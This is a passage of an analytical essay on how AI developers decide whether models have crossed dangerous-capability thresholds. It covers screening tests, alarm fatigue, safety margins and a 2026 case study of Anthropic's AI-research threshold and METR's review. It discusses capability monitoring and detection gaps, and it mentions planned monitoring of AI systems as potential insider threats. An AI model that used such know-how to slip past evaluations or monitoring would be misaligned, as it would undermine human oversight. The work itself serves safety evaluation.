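No later test can catch a crossing that the screen misses. A developer can check for such misses by running the costly test on a random sample of the checkpoints that the screen did not flag. Since a flagged checkpoint has a 35% chance of being above the threshold, even a developer with a loss ratio of 10 should have safeguards on while it waits for confirmation.

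### The rules in developers' documents

OpenAI's approach is close to a two-stage design. Its April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent model updates, alongside expert-led "deep dives." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, describes the automated evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous and less frequent. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, also starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and reserves fuller measures for more capable models.

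A committee then weighs the results. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. The group reviewed the evaluations of o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, according to the models' system card. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes measuring a model on "one or more proxy tasks" that should give strong evidence about a threshold. This leaves open what to do when the tasks give conflicting results.

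OpenAI has also acted on a warning before deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold as one reason for more urgent work on monitoring and containment. A sensible two-stage policy would respond to a positive screen in the same way.

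A committee using its judgment can notice that an alarm came from a broken test, or that two reassuring results share the same flaw, but nobody can calculate its error rates if it follows no stated rule. A developer could keep most of this flexibility by writing down a default rule before testing, such as declaring a crossing when two of five indicators raise an alarm, and publishing the reasons whenever the committee departs from it. The developer could also give the committee evaluation reports on unnamed older models that are clearly below the threshold, and count how often it wrongly declares a crossing.

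### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

False alarms may do further harm if people stop taking alarms seriously. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue and have measured it in staff who look after patients on bedside monitors. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units with 77 beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses checked 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

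Even a correct alarm may not require action. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital settings.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They compared how quickly nurses responded from outside the room after a patient's monitor had produced few or many alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours:

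| Unit | Alarms needing action | Response after fewer than 30 such alarms | Response after 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.9% | 2.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| General ward | 1.0% | 7.7 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The response times come from a statistical model, and the study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses with many alarms may simply have been busier. Paine and colleagues found only one other study of alarm numbers and response times. Nurses in that study took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest, but exposure to *false* alarms made no detectable difference.

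Staff may also learn which alarms they can safely leave. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, which rose by only a second with 128 more alarms per hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five more alarms per hour added a second. In interviews, one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, and a physician said colleagues ignored them because they assumed someone else was responsible.

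Reducing alarms has the same trade-off as moving any other cut-off. In a randomised trial that Paine and colleagues describe, lowering the oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. A 15-second delay before each alarm, which works like a small confirmatory test, would have cut alarms by a similar amount but slowed warnings when oxygen fell suddenly.

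### From the ward to the committee

A committee reading evaluation reports gets far fewer alarms than a nurse. If a developer releases six models a year and runs twenty indicators on each with a 5% false alarm rate, the committee will see about six false alarms a year, fewer than one intensive care bed produces in an hour. Committee members also have days to read a report, whereas alarms interrupt nurses while they are caring for other patients. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how a committee would behave from response times measured in hospitals.

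Warnings on doctors' screens are a closer comparison. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes, which are that doctors may have too much information to process or may grow used to seeing the same warning. Both could affect a committee that receives a long report in which the same saturated test raises an alarm for every new model.

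Committees also get worse feedback than nurses. A nurse who checks on the patient usually learns within minutes whether an alarm was false, but a committee may never learn whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its members could come to see an alarm as false merely because no disaster followed. Unlike nurses, they also have a reason to discount warnings, because they work for a company that wants to release the model.

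No one seems to have published a measurement of alarm fatigue at an AI developer, so we can only guess whether committees discount later alarms. Developers could find out by recording each flagged indicator, how long the committee took to respond, what it decided and why. Some precautions are easy enough to take without that evidence. In their reports, developers can separate the few results that could change the verdict from the routine ones, as hospital monitors separate severe alarms from minor ones. They can also make a named person responsible for answering each alarm in writing.

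## Setting margins and the time of the next test

If the first warning comes only when a model reaches the threshold, even a prompt response will be too late, because the developer may already be using the model widely and safeguards may take months to build. Developers therefore set a trigger below the threshold and start building safeguards or testing more closely when a model's estimated capability reaches the trigger. The distance between the trigger and the threshold is the margin.

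### What a margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers measurement error, including luck in the choice of tasks and errors in the human baseline.

Another part of the margin covers capability that the test failed to elicit. The size of this part depends on who else will try to elicit that capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous capability than Google puts into testing for it. Google does not expect this for AI research, where it is among the heaviest users, so it also judges that capability by how much its own research has sped up.

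The rest of the margin covers growth in capability. Between tests, the developer trains and uses newer versions of the model, and outsiders find better ways of using the released versions, even though their weights don't change. The margin has to cover this growth until the next test, plus any time the developer then needs to get safeguards ready. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot add safeguards to the copies later, so the margin has to cover every improvement that outsiders might make.

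### An eight-hour threshold

Suppose a capability threshold is a 50% time horizon of eight hours. The true horizon could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, a fourfold range. Horizons double every four months, and the developer tests its newest model every three months. The trigger is then

> trigger = threshold / (measurement factor × elicitation factor × growth factor)

The measurement factor is 2, because the true horizon could be double the estimate. The growth factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. If the test drew out everything the model can do, the elicitation factor is 1, and the trigger is 8 / (2 × 1 × 1.68), or about 2.4 hours. A model that scores just below the trigger could have a true horizon of almost 4.8 hours, and its successor could reach eight hours by the next test.

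Changing one assumption at a time moves the trigger as follows:

| Assumption changed | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 hours |
| True horizon at most 1.5 times the estimate | 3.2 hours |
| True horizon up to 3 times the estimate | 1.6 hours |
| Test every month | 3.4 hours |
| Test every six months | 1.4 hours |
| Horizons double every three months | 2.0 hours |
| Horizons double every seven months | 3.0 hours |
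| Test draws out only two-thirds of the true horizon | 1.6 hours |
| Safeguards take two months to prepare after an alarm | 1.7 hours |

A more precise test can raise the trigger. By adding long tasks, METR narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With the other assumptions unchanged, the same narrowing would raise the trigger from 1.1 hours to 2.1 hours.

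Multiplying the factors assumes that they all take their worst-case values at once. Suppose the elicitation factor could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, and horizons might double in as little as three months. The worst case for all three factors gives a trigger of 1.3 hours. If the errors are independent, the developer can instead use the middle estimate of each factor, express the uncertainties in doublings, and combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives a trigger of about 1.8 hours. The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed range for elicitation, which is usually a guess.

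The developer can also turn the formula round to find when the next test is due:

> months until the next test = doubling time × log₂[threshold / (measurement factor × estimate)]

| Estimated horizon now | Next test due within |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 months |
| 1 hour | 8 months |
| 2 hours | 4 months |
| 3 hours | 1.7 months |
| 4 hours or more | No time left |

If safeguards take two months to prepare, the test is due two months earlier in every row. In that case, a developer with a three-hour estimate should already have started preparing the safeguards. Testing at fixed intervals wastes effort when models are far from the threshold and leaves dangerous gaps when they are near it.

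### Guard bands

Factories and measuring laboratories have a standard procedure for the first part of a margin. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide known as JCGM 106 and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to decide whether an item meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. The specification sets a tolerance limit for the true value, and the inspector sets a separate acceptance limit for the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

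Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly at the tolerance limit has about a 50% chance of being over it. A common rule sets the guard band at twice the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the measurement error). If the errors are normally distributed, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. In the time-horizon example, the standard uncertainty is about half a doubling, so this rule puts the acceptance limit at four hours, one doubling below the eight-hour limit.

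The guide calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people who usually bear the cost. For AI models, these correspond to a missed crossing and a false alarm. (The guide's "false positive" is a false *acceptance*, so the term means the opposite of what it means for a capability test.)

One example in the guide shows how to derive the guard band from an acceptable risk. A manufacturer's ball bearings must wobble by less than 2 micrometres. About 4.2% of them fail, and the inspection has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. To keep the consumer's risk to 0.1%, the manufacturer has to reject every bearing that measures above about 1.7 micrometres. It then scraps good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output, so nearly two-thirds of the rejects meet the specification.

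A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, using a radar with a 2% standard uncertainty, should issue a ticket only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more. A developer that presumes "not crossed" until the evidence shows otherwise applies the same rule, which is hard to justify if a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm.

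Guard bands are the closest established procedure, but they cover only measurement error. OIML assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant bias they know about, whereas AI evaluators rarely know how much their elicitation understates a model's capability. Unlike a ball bearing, an AI model can also improve between tests. Finally, a manufacturer can measure thousands of bearings to learn how many are bad, but a developer has to guess the prior probability that its model has crossed the threshold.

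### How quickly tests notice a crossing

A margin also fails if the developer has no tests suited to the capabilities near the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem by placing danger on a single scale, with each test targeting one level. It assumes that a test can miss a capability the AI has but never detects one it lacks. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can never be too high.

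The sensitivity of the tests at each level is a rate, *r*. If *r* is constant, the chance that the tests have detected a crossing once the model is a distance *d* past the threshold is

> chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*r* × *d*)

On average, the estimate is about 1/*r* below the true danger, though the gap is smaller near the bottom of the scale. If *r* varies, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level replaces *r* × *d*.

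In the simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. In two of the four cases, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators had no money for harder tests.

| Test sensitivity | Average lag before detection | Crossings never detected |
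|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Low throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| High up to level 6, then very low | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Low up to level 6, then very low | 1.27 steps | 40% |

Only detected crossings count toward the lag, so it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the tests get worse and late detections become misses. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they caught past crossings could therefore mistake worse tests for better ones.

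By the same formula, a 95% chance of an alarm by the time the model reaches the threshold requires a trigger about 3/*r* below it. That margin is 1.5 levels for the sensitive tests and 6 for the weak ones. The threshold is only 5 levels above the bottom of the scale, so no trigger would give the weak tests a 95% chance.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities. If evaluators test only near the frontier, their underestimate grows over time. If they test only around a distant threshold, they see no trend and may cut funding because nothing seems to be happening. In another simulation, competition makes developers cut spending on new tests. The early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but they then fall far behind just past the threshold.

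The model is more useful for planning tests than for setting a numerical margin. Its makers say they could not easily infer *r* from real evaluations. The model also excludes false positives, which they acknowledge occur in practice, so it cannot be used to estimate the consequences of setting a trigger too low.

However, the gap in testing that it describes is real. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, Mary Phuong explained that the tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical. She said the tests were well short of the level that would justify radical action, and that developing tests at the threshold itself would take more work.

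### What developers have published

| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until October 2024 | Every three months | Room for a sixfold scale-up |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Early-warning tests, with no stated size |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again after a material gain in capability | "Safety buffer", with no stated size |
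| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No stated size |

The older policies gave more numbers. Google DeepMind's original *Frontier Safety Framework* roughly equated a sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. A testing interval based on effective compute shortens automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate that Anthropic's current policy uses as an illustration, a sixfold increase would take about ten months. If it grew ninefold every six months, the same increase would take about five.

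In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. In the eight-hour example, three days of growth would raise a model's horizon by less than 2%, but the longer interval would lower the trigger from 2.4 hours to 1.4 hours. The extra time justifies that lower trigger only if it recovers a large elicitation shortfall, about 40% of the true horizon in this example. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

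Google's current framework has the clearest structure. Its "alert threshold" covers the growth part of a margin, since it is designed to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually safeguards. The April 2026 edition added tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks below the critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards. These act as early-warning levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment.

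Google may test more often or move an alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also update the threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Such an update is reasonable when better evidence has narrowed the measurement error. But without a published buffer, outsiders cannot tell whether Google changed the threshold for that reason or just so that the model would no longer reach it. A developer that published the factors behind its buffer would have to explain which one had changed before raising the threshold.

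Anthropic's reporting cycle sets deadlines for publishing an analysis, which is different from setting a trigger. The company must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The policy suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible for AI research, but it does not set any.

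### Choosing between wide and narrow margins

With a wide margin, safeguards start while a model is still well below the threshold. In the original example, a model's true horizon takes seven months to rise from 2.4 hours to eight. If the developer tested every three months and its estimates were exact, it would start safeguards four to seven months early.

The loss ratio determines how much of this caution is worthwhile. Suppose the half-to-double range is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A model that scores exactly 2.4 hours then has a 2.5% chance of having a successor above the threshold by the next test. That matches the cut-off for a loss ratio of about 40. Other ratios give other triggers:

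| Loss ratio | Trigger | Earliest start of safeguards, if estimates are exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 hours | 3 months before the crossing |
| 10 | 3.0 hours | 5.7 months before |
| 100 | 2.1 hours | 7.8 months before |

Giving a missed crossing ten times as much weight, by raising the ratio from 10 to 100, adds only about two months of early safeguards. Testing every month instead of every three months would remove those two months. More frequent testing is therefore one way to use a cautious trigger without starting safeguards even earlier, provided that rushing doesn't make the tests worse.

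The developer could also use two triggers. When the estimate reaches 2.4 hours, the developer could begin monthly tests with more tasks and start preparing safeguards. If these tests reduced the measurement factor to 1.5, it could wait until the estimate reached 4.5 hours to switch the safeguards on, which would still be about two to three months early. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice. When a model can remove a known barrier to harm, developers may apply precautionary safeguards or move on to a more demanding test, such as a simulation of much of the attack.

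The developer also needs a plan for a model that reaches the trigger before the safeguards are ready. In its first framework, Google DeepMind promised either to pause deployment or development or to add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. More precise tests help only if measurement error accounts for much of the margin, and they give the developer no extra time if the model really is close to the threshold.

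### Reopening a verdict

A "not crossed" verdict should have an expiry date, calculated from the capability estimate and the expected growth. The developer should reopen the verdict sooner if capabilities start growing faster, if someone finds a way to get much better performance from the model, or if an audit finds errors in the test. The developer should also consider evidence from real use, as Google does by including post-release monitoring and reported incidents in its assessments.

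New evidence changes the verdict if it pushes the probability of a crossing past the loss-ratio cut-off, even if it doesn't prove a crossing. But evaluators under deadline pressure may look for reasons to dismiss the evidence. Bova and colleagues list this as a barrier to effective testing, because a developer can detect a danger early, dismiss the warning as a false positive, and still treat the model as safe.

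Reversing a "crossed" verdict calls for applying the same rule to all the evidence, including the result that led to the verdict. Suppose a model scores 2.7 hours, above the 2.4-hour trigger, and then 2.2 hours on a second test. The geometric mean of the two is 2.44 hours, which is still above the trigger, although the second result alone would clear the model. If the second test used fresh tasks and its errors were independent, the measurement factor falls from 2 to about 1.6 and the trigger rises to 2.9 hours, so the developer can justify clearing the model. If the second test reused the same tasks, most of the error is common to both results, so the trigger stays near 2.4 hours and the verdict should stand.

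Anthropic's policy contains part of such a procedure. When the company has deployed a model internally between risk reports, it must discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. If it reviewed past "not crossed" verdicts the same way, it would learn how often its margins had been too narrow.

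## A worked case: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

In February and August 2026, Anthropic decided that its models had not crossed its threshold for AI-driven research. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. In between, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company examining how fast its research was moving. The dispute was mostly about how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and several of the main estimates were very close to the cut-off.

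### What counts as a doubling

A developer can cross this threshold in two ways. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to the first, which is replacing the whole research staff at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the policy defines as packing two years of progress at the baseline rate into a single year. Zinner sets out the conditions attached to it:

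1. Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
2. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

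The policy warns that doubling the pace is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five writing code and five waiting for experiments. If AI halves the coding time, the researchers are twice as productive at coding, but the project still takes seven and a half weeks, so the pace rises by only a third.

Once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it plans to have "eyes on everything", which means recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole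 industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

### The February verdict

Anthropic concluded in its February risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. It based its verdict of "not crossed" mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

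The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests. It counts against a crossing only to the extent that someone would have noticed one and published it within a few months, and a company that had automated its research might prefer not to disclose it.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, although AI could speed up research substantially well before that. It asked for more leading indicators, measures that change early enough to give warning. By August, the main question had become how to account for this speedup before full automation.

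### The August verdict

The next risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Models still had room to improve on one test, CoBench. Mythos 5 reportedly scored 50.3% and Model 2, an internal model, 62.8%, against a mark of 85%. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

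Luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain why Model 2 scored below the 85% mark. Even if CoBench had only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for Model 2 would end at about 75%. But two more gains as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take a successor past 85%, so the result is reassuring only for a limited time. The result also describes what one model can do, which bears more on the first way of crossing the threshold than on the second. A company could double its pace with a model that fails a third of such tasks if its staff used it heavily for the rest.

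Anthropic had other indicators for the pace itself. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

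METR's criticism seems fair. "Less than two" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, but a reader would respond to those numbers very differently. The public wording said only that the estimate was below the cut-off, which tells readers little when the estimate is this close to it.

Anthropic published further estimates in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

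### What METR found in the autumn

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

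The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Alternative ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

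Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

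The estimates describe different dates and different sets of models:

| Estimate | What it describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | The position in mid-July | Less than 2 |
| Private version, by METR's calculation | The position in mid-July | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | The position in September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Benchmark trend without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
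| METR's benchmark slope | Benchmark trend to October, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment | The position in October | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore doesn't show that research sped up by that much in a few weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz notes that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the trend, which someone could argue for if they looked only at public models.

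METR's finding that an earlier crossing was plausible concerns only the models that existed on 15 July. Evidence from Models 3 and 4 shows where Anthropic stood relative to the threshold in October, but it can't show that the August verdict was wrong when Anthropic reached it.

### How probable was a doubling?

The benchmark slope gives a rough probability that the October pace was more than twice the old one. The calculation requires assuming that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that, before the measurement, no speed-up seemed much more likely than any other.

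The width of METR's interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 on that scale:

> (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.16

With the curve centred on 1.9, a true ratio of 2 is only about a third of a standard deviation above the estimate:

> (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.16 = 0.32

With the curve centred on 1.9, the chance of being above 2 is about 37%. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, at 2.05, would raise the chance to 56%. If 2 is taken as the middle of the range for METR's overall judgment of "about twice", the chance is necessarily 50%.

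Under the loss-ratio rule, the probability cut-offs are 50%, 9% and 1% for loss ratios of 1, 10 and 100. A developer that considered the two errors equally bad could reasonably go either way. At a ratio of 10 or 100, the probability that the speed condition is met is well above the cut-off for acting. If that probability is 37%, the decision changes at a loss ratio of only 1.7.

A lower estimate of the acceleration can change this. If the estimate were centred on 1.4, the figure from all developers' models, with the same spread, the probability of a doubling would be about 1%. Giving the two analyses equal weight would make it 19%, still above the cut-off for a loss ratio of 10.

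The result also depends on the baseline, as it did for human experts. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 10% faster than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7, and the probability of a doubling would fall to 18%.

### If only AI's contribution counts

All these figures concern the total pace, whatever caused it. Suppose the total pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, short of a doubling. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace.

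A stricter reading compares today's pace with what it would be today without AI. If other factors alone have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, a total of 2 means that AI makes research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. For AI to double the pace on this reading, the total must reach 2.4.

The table treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval centred on 2:

| What has to double | Total pace needed | Probability from the benchmark slope | Probability from METR's overall judgment | Loss ratio at which the verdict changes |
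|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total pace, compared with the past | 2 | 37% | 50% | 1.7 or 1 |
| The old pace plus AI's contribution | 2.25 | 14% | 29% | 6 or 2.4 |
| The pace compared with today's pace without AI | 2.67 | 2% | 9% | 59 or 10 |

At a loss ratio of 10, the first two readings justify stronger safeguards. Under the third, the benchmark slope does not justify them, and METR's overall judgment is almost exactly at the cut-off. At a ratio of 100, even the smallest probability in the table is high enough to justify them.

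METR said only that values near 1.3 and 3 would not surprise it, which is a looser statement than a 95% interval. If the range were an 80% interval, the 9% in the last row would become 19%.

The 80% share is also a guess. If AI supplied only 60% of the acceleration, the second reading would require a total pace of 2.67 and the third a total pace of 6. The third reading is therefore extremely sensitive to this share, which METR called substantially uncertain and for which Anthropic withheld most of the supporting evidence.

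The policy supports more than one of these readings, but the first seems the most natural. The third condition requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would add little if Anthropic had already subtracted everything else. The second condition sounds more like the strict reading, because it mentions the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Under the first reading, an AI share of 80%, or even 60%, would be enough.

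### The July models

No one has published an interval for the July estimate. If its uncertainty were about as large as that of the October slope, a central estimate of 1.97 would give a 46% chance of a doubling. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which lowers that probability. But the central estimate would have to be about 1.6 for the probability to fall below the 9% cut-off for a loss ratio of 10.

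The researchers at Anthropic and METR who leaned towards "not crossed" for July may have put the probability of a crossing at 45% or at 5%. At a loss ratio of 10, those two probabilities lead to different decisions. METR had criticised the February survey for the same ambiguity.

The loss ratio for this threshold may well be modest, since METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But a false alarm would also do less harm than it does for many thresholds. Anthropic would soon need the extra logging and security anyway if progress continued, so a false alarm would mainly bring them in early. After a missed crossing, Anthropic would be speeding up its research without the monitoring it had planned for that stage. A ratio below 2 seems hard to defend, and a ratio of 2 is enough to justify a "crossed" verdict in October on the first reading of the threshold.

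### Data, definition and burden of proof

Some of the disagreement is about data. The newest part of the trend contains only about a year of models, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check. More models and better tests would help. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not all agree either.

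The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Evidently, a new technique can make a trend steeper without AI doing much of the research. Rodriguez argues that a breakthrough, a hiring spree or new data might have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument makes a large AI contribution more plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

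Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data, because people use "twice as fast" to mean different things. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute. In informal polls in October, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Both estimates are of productivity, which the policy distinguishes from the pace of progress.

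Anthropic's automation index measures something different. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight. It had not reached full autonomy in any measured area, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That counts against the first way of crossing the threshold, but it is weak evidence about the second, because METR was told that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people.

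The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The benchmark interval includes 2 and extends to 2.8, so someone who presumed "not crossed" could keep the old verdict, while someone who required Anthropic to rule out a crossing could not accept that verdict. Estimating the slope to another decimal place would not resolve this, and Anthropic's policy does not set the burden of proof.

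### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine precisely. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

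This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods. It is a weaker argument for withholding the probability that Anthropic assigned to a crossing, the loss ratio it used, or the result that would have changed its verdict, because none of these would obviously help a competitor. Anthropic could publish all three and still redact the supporting evidence. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even critical outside reviewers may soften their criticism.

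### The November determination

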